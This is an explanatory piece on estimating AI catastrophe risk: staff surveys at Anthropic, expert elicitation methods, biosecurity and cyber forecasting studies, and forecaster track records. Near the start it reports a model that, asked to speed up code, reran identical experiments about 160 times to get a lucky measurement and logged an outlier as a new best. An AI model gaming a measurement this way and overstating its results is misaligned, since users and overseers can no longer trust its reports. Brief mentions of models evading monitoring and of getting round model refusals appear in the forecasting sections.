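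By then the survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic said that its main reason for placing Mythos Preview below the threshold was its own extensive daily use of the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and watching how their research was going. Anthropic admitted that the grounds were hard to show to outsiders, so it published examples of the model's failures to give them some idea. In one, a user had asked the model to make some code faster. The model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Readers can judge whether a competent junior researcher would do that, but they see only the examples Anthropic chose.

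In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this was still far from doubling the speed of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. By its estimate, a doubling would take a gain about ten times larger. If progress grows as a power of productivity, that means

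40^a ≈ 2, so a ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

A fourfold gain in productivity would then speed up progress by only about 30%. If the exponent were 0.5, the same gain would double the rate of progress. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the exponent as on the survey, and staff can't infer the exponent from their own daily work.

Anthropic also began to track the pace of improvement with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Progress up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts split the trend. The index couldn't show whether AI had caused the acceleration, so Anthropic interviewed the people who had made the advances, and they said they had done so without significant help from AI. Anthropic called these accounts its most direct evidence, and also the part it could least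 support in public. It was again relying on what its staff said, though about specific events they had taken part in.

Anthropic also looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it had checked only the positive claims.

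For its August 2026 report, Anthropic tested how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5, and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. The capabilities index put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the model because Anthropic built it for internal work without giving it a broad range of skills.

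Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and systems. Anthropic judged that its research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Test scores can be compared between models without asking anyone's opinion, but someone still has to decide which score would mean that a model could replace a researcher. The company also has to estimate how fast research would go without AI, which is partly why METR later went inside Anthropic to examine this itself.

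### A better questionnaire

A company can survey its staff at almost no cost, and most of the flaws in the February survey are easy to fix. The main part of a better form could be this short:

1. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that this model could already do all the work of an entry-level researcher on your team, including week-long tasks with unclear instructions?
2. What is the probability that it could do so three months from today, with the tools you expect to have by then?
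3. Which versions of the model have you used, for roughly how many hours, and for what kind of work?
4. What is the most difficult task it has completed for you, and what is the easiest one it has failed?

Numerical answers distinguish someone who thinks the risk is 40% from someone who thinks it is 0.1%. People aren't used to giving very small probabilities, so some will write 1% when they mean "no". But the company can ask those people whether they really mean one chance in a hundred, which it can't do if they answer "unlikely".

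The wording doesn't indicate which answer the company expects, and it specifies what the job includes. In February some people seem to have pictured an easier job, and Anthropic discovered this only because their answers were worrying. Asking separately about now and three months from now also distinguishes a judgment about a model that people have used from a forecast about tools that don't exist yet.

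Asking about exposure lets the company survey both heavy and occasional users and compare their answers. If people with 100 hours of use give much higher probabilities than people with five, an average over the whole group hides the most useful finding. METR recommended that Anthropic describe what kind of access people had to the model and for how long. The version they used also matters, since the February answers were based partly on use of versions before the final one.

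Employees' first answers should be anonymous, because an employee may not want to be the person whose answer delays a release. The company can still follow up if someone outside the team responsible for the release has the names. That person should send every respondent the same clarifying question and keep both the original and revised answers.

The company should then publish the whole distribution, before and after any follow-up. Suppose ten people say 1% and six say 40%. The mean is about 16%, the same as if all sixteen had said 16%. But in the first case, the company should hear the six people's reasons before it decides anything. The distribution would also have shown at once that someone hadn't answered. If the company writes down in advance which results would lead it to add safeguards or investigate further, it can't choose an interpretation after seeing the numbers.

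Surveying more than 16 people would also help. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work between February and April 2026, so a much larger sample is feasible. However, one company may not have that many people who have used an unreleased model for long.

These changes don't make staff well calibrated. The company could test calibration by also asking for the probability of a few events that will be settled within weeks, such as the model finishing a particular project by a certain date without help. If someone does badly on these questions, their other answers on the form deserve less weight.

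## Asking outside experts for probabilities

A developer's staff know its models well, but few have practical experience of growing viruses or breaching a bank's security. For those parts of a threat model, the developer can consult outside specialists through expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardise such a procedure in 1975, and its use has since spread from reactor safety to fields such as volcanology, public health and banking.

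Asking experts for probabilities works best for things that scientists could measure in theory but not in practice. Colson and Cooke's example is the toxicity of a new substance in humans. The chance that a novice could make a dangerous virus with an AI model's help is similar, because an experiment could measure it but nobody should run one. The chance that a terrorist group will try to make such a virus is different because it depends on what people decide to do.

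### The procedure

The organiser first chooses the experts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has run many elicitations, recommends picking people who between them hold all the major views in the field. A poll, by contrast, aims for a representative sample. Reputation is a poor guide to who will do well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which the experts' rankings of one another matched their years of experience and publications, but not their performance.

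Next, the organiser defines an event that people can check later. "A serious biological incident involving AI" is too vague. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. That definition specifies a cause, a size and a date, although investigators might still disagree about whether people caused a particular epidemic.

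The experts then all get the same evidence. When Morgan interviews experts, a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature often comes along and points out studies that seem to contradict an answer. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study, but more often the expert knows it and has a reason to distrust it that is worth recording.

Each expert answers in private. Asking for the extremes before the best guess helps, because people who start from one number tend to adjust too little from it. In Morgan's example, a colleague says that a drive to the airport could take at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65 minutes.

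The experts may then see each other's reasons and revise their answers, and the organiser may combine the answers into one. The main methods differ most in these last steps.

| | Delphi method | IDEA protocol | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Estimates with reasons | Best guess, lowest and highest plausible values, and confidence in that range | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, including for questions with known answers |
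| Sharing reasons | The organiser passes anonymous answers and reasons to everyone | The group discusses them with a facilitator | Not required, though some organisers hold a discussion beforehand |
| Revised answers | Several rounds, in the hope of consensus | One more private answer, with no need for consensus | None |
| Combining | The consensus, or an average if there is none | An average or median of the second answers | An average weighted by scores on the known-answer questions |

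Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without either knowing who the other is, and it can be run by post or email. But participants who see that their answers are far from the group's may move towards them just to fit in, so agreement at the end doesn't prove that the arguments were good.

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. The discussion lets experts notice when they have read a question differently, which would have helped with Anthropic's February survey. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets. The protocol is still spreading. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to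 people who run trials for rare diseases.

Roger Cooke's classical model has the advantage of testing the experts. With the other two methods, an organiser can find out what the experts think without learning whether any of them are good at this kind of estimate.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that recommendations on almost every choice of method for eliciting expert judgments lacked empirical support.

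### How Cooke's model scores an expert

Suppose an expert answers ten questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each. A 5th percentile of 20 means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 20. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bands, and if the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them, from lowest band to highest.

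The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from these. Let s be the actual shares, p the expected ones, and m the number of questions. Then

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Calibration score = 1 − F(2m × I)

I is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more. F is the cumulative distribution function of a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, because the first three shares determine the fourth. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so higher is better.

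Take an expert with one true answer in the lowest band, four in each of the middle bands and one in the highest:

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044

Multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 0.89, and the score is 0.83. The same calculation gives very different results for other experts.

| True answers in each band | 2m × I | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
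| 1, 2, 5, 2 | 4.74 | 0.19 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The first score is the highest possible on ten questions, because each band must contain a whole number of answers. The second example comes from TU Delft's *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores*. Seven of the ten true answers were above the expert's medians, so this expert tends to guess low. The third expert is overconfident, because six true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

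Cooke (2022) acknowledges in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but the differences are usually large. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies with about 320 experts. Only 87 of the experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

Experts could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so each also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The organiser multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and scales the remaining products so that the weights sum to one. Information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

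In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 questions with known answers, and their scores determined how much weight each expert's judgments received. Two experts received about 35% and 65% of the weight, and the other seven received none. The expert who gave the narrowest ranges on the questions of interest had a calibration score of about two in a billion. The weighted average was better calibrated than an equal-weight average of all nine experts, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.044.

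That comparison overstates the benefit of weighting, because the organisers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with some questions and tested them on others, the weighted average still beat the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. This is decent evidence, although Cooke devised the method. However, no one later observed the true answers to the questions that the experts in these studies had been hired to answer.

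### Known-answer questions for AI risk

General knowledge questions are unsuitable for testing experts' probability judgments, because experts answer them no better than other people and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) think the best test questions ask for predictions about the subject being studied that can be checked soon afterwards. Questions about past facts from a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

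For AI risk, an organiser could ask for percentiles on quantities such as these:

- the share of novices who will complete a laboratory task in an unpublished trial
- the number of ways around a model's safeguards that a red team will find in its first week
- an unreleased model's score on a test of hacking skills
- the share of suspicious DNA orders that suppliers will let through in an audit

It is unclear whether experts who score well on these tests are also good at estimating the risk of catastrophe. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think that skill at one type of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The chance of a catastrophe is a single, very small probability, and it depends on whether anyone tries to cause one, which we can't learn from how novices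 behave in a laboratory.

One trial allows a partial check of such forecasts. In summer 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models, including some without their biological safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 people predicted before they knew the result. Thirty were superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

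| Median prediction of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. There were only 17 of them, so part of the gap could be chance. The trial result is also uncertain. These percentages represent five people in one group and four in the other, with about 76 in each, so the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit from AI.

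The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. The 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. Keeping only the best predictors would have produced a similar median and left much of the disagreement.

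Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and saw each other's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but the forecasters saw the result and each other's predictions at the same time, so some may have just moved towards the group.

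### How the format changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute has shown that people's estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how they are asked. Alongside a forecasting tournament on existential risks, it surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed examples of low-probability events to people from the same sample and had them answer in odds. Their estimates of the probability of extinction fell by about six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 5% into one in 20 million.

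A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the tournament, suggested that high estimates of AI risk might just be a product of the percentage scale. People who see a percentage sign tend to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. Another reader pointed out that a list of very rare events could likewise lower people's estimates. The institute changed the scale and added the list at the same time, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. It also can't show which answer was closer to what people believed, and many of them may have had no stable belief to report.

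Superforecasters practise with probabilities, and specialists in AI risk have often settled on a number before anyone asks, so the response format would probably affect both groups' answers less than it affected the graduates'. An organiser can test this by randomly assigning half of a panel to answer in percentages and the other half in odds. If the two medians differ by a factor of a hundred, a decision shouldn't depend on either.

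### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For the 2025 study of biological risk, the institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants first gave a baseline probability for the epidemic in 2028, then new probabilities for 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a specified level of ability. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers finding faults in laboratory experiments.

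| Scenario | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. One set of safeguards was to keep model weights closed, so that outsiders can't download and modify the model, and to make its refusals harder to get around. The other was to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By the experts' figures, the two sets together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. This estimate assumes that governments and companies adopt the safeguards, and the experts had no example to check it against.

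The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025. Most participants thought that no model would do so until after 2030. A model had probably also reached the level that another scenario set for answering long questions about biological threats.

The first panel's 1.5% may not be the right estimate now that a model has passed the test, because people who imagine a surprising test result also imagine the world that would produce it, perhaps one where AI is advancing quickly in every area. The result may mean less when it actually happens. The 77 forecasters in the later study gave a median of 0.3% after o3 had matched the virologists, even though their definition of an outbreak was broader. They were a different group, and some may not have known about o3, but their answer suggests that passing the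 test raised people's estimates much less than the first panel had expected.

The forecasters did think that success in the laboratory would raise the risk. If a repeat of the Active Site trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median probability of a 2028 outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### From test scores to the risk of a cyberattack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has used expert elicitation to convert test scores into estimates of risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve, and the experts estimated the probability that a group of attackers with that model would succeed in developing malware. Repeating this with increasingly hard tasks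 produces a curve that relates task difficulty to the probability of success. An assessor can then look up a new model's result on the curve without assembling another panel.

This uses experts' time efficiently, but they have to guess a lot from one task. A model that solves a difficult puzzle may still fail at the tedious parts of an attack. The curve also stops being useful once models score near the maximum on the test.

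The group's later work covers whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a two-round IDEA study with nine experts and two benchmarks. One of its risk models, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, had ten risk factors, the separate quantities that determine the total harm. The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. For each estimate, an expert had to give a best guess, two bounds, a level of confidence and a written reason, which meant supplying 200 numbers in the first round.

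Splitting the problem up like this helps people find where they disagree. One expert may think AI mostly attracts more attackers, while another thinks it mostly makes each attack more likely to succeed. The nine experts were a convenience sample, though, so their range of views may be narrower than the field's. Errors also compound: if a model multiplies four factors that are each 50% too high, the result is about five times the correct value (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

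Combining experts' estimates too early can also produce an overall probability that none of them believes. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI takes the median of the experts' first answers before the discussion, to limit the effect of outliers. This is harmless as a summary for the group, but it can mislead if used in the risk calculation. Suppose an attack has two stages, and one expert gives them success probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the other gives 10% and 90%. Both think the attack has a 9% chance of success (0.9 × 0.1), but taking the midpoint for each stage gives 25% (0.5 × 0.5). It is safer to run the calculation separately for each expert and then compare the results.

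Because human panels are slow, some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate these simulated panels and mentions earlier work that used both human and simulated experts for cyber risk models. In another earlier study, the models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's. A simulated panel could provide thousands of estimates cheaply. But ten copies of one model learned from the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different careers.

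### Morgan's warnings and the replies

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), published in the US National Academy of Sciences' journal, Morgan warned against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It makes sense only when people must decide before research could settle the question. A company that asks virologists what novices can do, when it could pay for a trial, is misusing the method.

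In the talk from the same year, Morgan also warned that people can know a lot about a subject and still be unable to predict it. This is most likely when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Using words such as "likely" instead of numbers does not solve the problem. When members of a US government science board assigned numbers to such words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude.

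Morgan generally advises against combining experts' answers. If two experts have different theories of how something works, the average may fit neither, so showing the whole range of answers is more honest.

Defenders of Cooke's model accept much of this. Colson and Cooke agree with Morgan that predictive expertise may not exist where behaviour determines the outcome, and that a single combined answer isn't always best. But they point out that a decision or a larger model often needs one probability distribution. If the organiser doesn't combine the answers, the person making the decision will do it informally, and probably less well.

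The fiercer dispute is over whether to weight experts by their scores. Bolger and Rowe, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), questioned whether unequal weights help much. Cooke replied in the same issue, under the same title, that they had ignored a large amount of public data on how experts perform. For AI catastrophe, this dispute matters less than Morgan's point about prediction, because even the best weights can't help if nobody on the panel can predict what attackers will do.

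An organiser can at least ask the two kinds of question separately. Virologists could estimate how often a serious attempt to make a weapon would succeed, and the organiser could then show the risk for different numbers of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, one attempt a year gives a 1% annual risk and ten give 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Readers can then see how much the final number depends on the virologists' estimate and how much on a guess about the number of terrorist attempts.

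## Checking whether expert probabilities can be trusted

The people who forecast the Active Site trial learned within months how far off they had been. People who estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction will never get that kind of feedback, but many of them have also made near-term predictions, some of which can now be scored.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to people who had recently published at either of two major conferences, and 738 responded, about 17% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to people who had published in any of six conferences and journals. Invitations reached 18,459 people, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

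Each respondent got one of several questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", chosen at random.

| Probability that the outcome results from | 2022: median, mean (answers) | 2023: median, mean (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
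| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the first row. But its median estimate was twice as high in both years. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the two means in 2023 differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline should have lowered the probability, but the median didn't change.

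The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. A journalist can therefore accurately report the researchers' estimate as either 5%, the median, or 16%, the mean.

Almost everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and 38% gave at least 10%. The mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022. None of these questions covers extinction alone. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, so it is misleading to report that researchers see a 5% chance of everyone dying.

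The answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. The equivalent date for every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The form of the question mattered too. Some respondents named the year by which the task milestone would have a 50% chance, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

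The percentage scale may also inflate small probabilities, as it seems to have done for college graduates who answered first in percentages and then in odds. AI Impacts doubts that this explains the 5% estimate, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%.

### Who chooses to answer

People who care about a risk are more likely to answer questions about it. At a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a close variant of the first extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event, about ten times the researchers' median. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who attended.

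AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", paying respondents $50 and sending several reminders. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, which means few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. The number of respondents listed beside each of those questions is small because the questions were randomly assigned, but some critics took it to mean that hardly anyone had answered them.

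AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the figure doesn't depend on people with a special interest in AI risk. But this is also a reason to doubt that the 5% reflects expertise. It may just be the number people choose when they think something is unlikely but not absurd. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

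None of these checks covers the 85% who never responded. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. Suppose the share among the people who didn't respond was x. The share among everyone invited would then be

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × x

The true median would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have given a probability of at least 5%. That is only nine percentage points lower than the share among people who did respond. The known differences between groups are modest and don't all point the same way. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, while people who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond but gave higher probabilities of disaster. It would take an enormous bias to make concern about catastrophe rare among researchers, so the finding that many are concerned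 is much more reliable than the exact median.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute sought more careful answers by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on the various risks. Participants exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts over four stages. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

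The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. These were the median probabilities by 2100 at the end of the tournament:

| | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes the convergence between the groups as minimal. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that the specialists thought about one AI catastrophe in four would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in six. These fractions are fairly close, so most of the disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

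People with a financial incentive to be persuasive argued for months without settling the question. Perhaps the arguments on both sides were weak, or perhaps the two groups started from different views of how the world works, which no single argument could change.

### Who underestimated AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons.

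Superforecasters and specialists both forecast AI progress poorly. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that later happened. The specialists did better, but still gave those outcomes only 24.6% on average.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2025 it asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved math problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems in September 2026. If that counts as a yes, the first group gets a Brier score of 0.04 or better and the second 0.49 or worse, so the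 panel's forecasts of the same event ranged from very good to very bad.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the AI writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd is also a member of the panel, and his forecasts were mostly more bullish than the average.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
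| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Models got there in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
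| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024) | By October 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

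One of Todd's own mistakes was to expect test scores to rise by a steady number of points. On Todd's account, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and then predicts a rise from 10% to 12% will guess far too low. Todd also gave too little weight to signs that progress had sped up in 2024.

Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, made numerical predictions for many measures of AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo, whose own group produced the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on those measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate was 75%. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

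The results in Todd's comparison are also less independent than they look, because test scores, task lengths and revenue all tend to rise together when models improve faster than expected. Missing several of these forecasts in the same direction is closer to one large mistake than to several separate ones. The groups did make that mistake, but it shows only how they did in one period of unusually fast progress.

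### What Anthropic's staff expect

People at AI companies expect much faster change than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with US adults. The survey took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| | Anthropic staff | US public |
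|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (workers) |
| Say AI cuts a task it suits to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% (people who use AI at work) |

Forecasts from inside AI companies have recently been closer to the truth than the public's, which is some reason to take the staff seriously. However, people who expect AI to matter a great deal are more likely to join an AI company, and AI can help with their work more easily than with most jobs. Many also gain financially if AI succeeds. Todd's scores for company leaders may not apply to other employees, and nobody can score the forecasts for 2030 yet.

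The survey also shows that people can disagree about what AI will be able to do and still agree about what would follow. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues studied economic effects, and the same may not hold for catastrophe. The persuasion tournament suggests it doesn't, because specialists and superforecasters read the same arguments about advanced AI and still gave very different probabilities of disaster.

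### Why this doesn't validate anyone's p(doom)

It is tempting to conclude that since the superforecasters were too sceptical about AI progress, their low estimate of extinction must also be too low. To see how far that argument goes, split the estimate in two:

P(extinction) = P(very powerful AI by 2100) × P(extinction, given such AI)

Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by putting the first probability at 50% and the second at 0.76%. If recent progress persuaded this person that very powerful AI was certain to arrive, the estimate would double to 0.76%, still only about a quarter of the specialists' 3%. Most of the gap would come from the second probability, and mathematics test scores provide little evidence about that. Faster progress could also raise the second probability by leaving less time to make AI safe, but any estimate of how much the extra time would help is another unchecked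 judgment.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world may also go wrong in different ways from forecasts of its abilities. People underestimated what models could do, but Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who inferred the economic effects from test scores alone might have predicted them less well. A catastrophe likewise depends on more than ability, including what people use the models for and how well defences work.

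The most direct way to check experts' risk estimates is to see whether forecasters who did well on short-term questions gave higher or lower ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes this as one of the aims of the tournament. The institute found no clear link in either direction, so short-term accuracy hasn't so far shown whose risk estimates to believe. The forecasters who best predicted the Active Site trial's results also disagreed about the risk of a major outbreak.

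Extinction forecasts have a further problem, which no amount of skill can fix. Scoring a small probability takes a lot of cases. In 100 independent cases, the chance of seeing no event at all is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

where p is the true risk in each case. If the true risk is 1%, this is 37%. If it is 3%, it is 5%. So 100 uneventful cases would be decent evidence against 3%, but would fit comfortably with 1%. To cast the same doubt on 1%, a researcher would need about 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%).

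Only one outcome can test the forecasts of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% probability, and the specialists gave it 97%. Extinction would favour the specialists by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03. By Bayes' rule, someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

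Predicting smaller harms would be a better test of forecasters. They could give probabilities for the number of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks next year, or for a model evading its developer's monitoring and causing a stated amount of damage. Such events are common enough to score and resemble a catastrophe more than a programming test does. But a forecaster who predicts small accidents well may not be able to predict the largest ones, which require several defences to fail together.

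### Whether governments should use these probabilities

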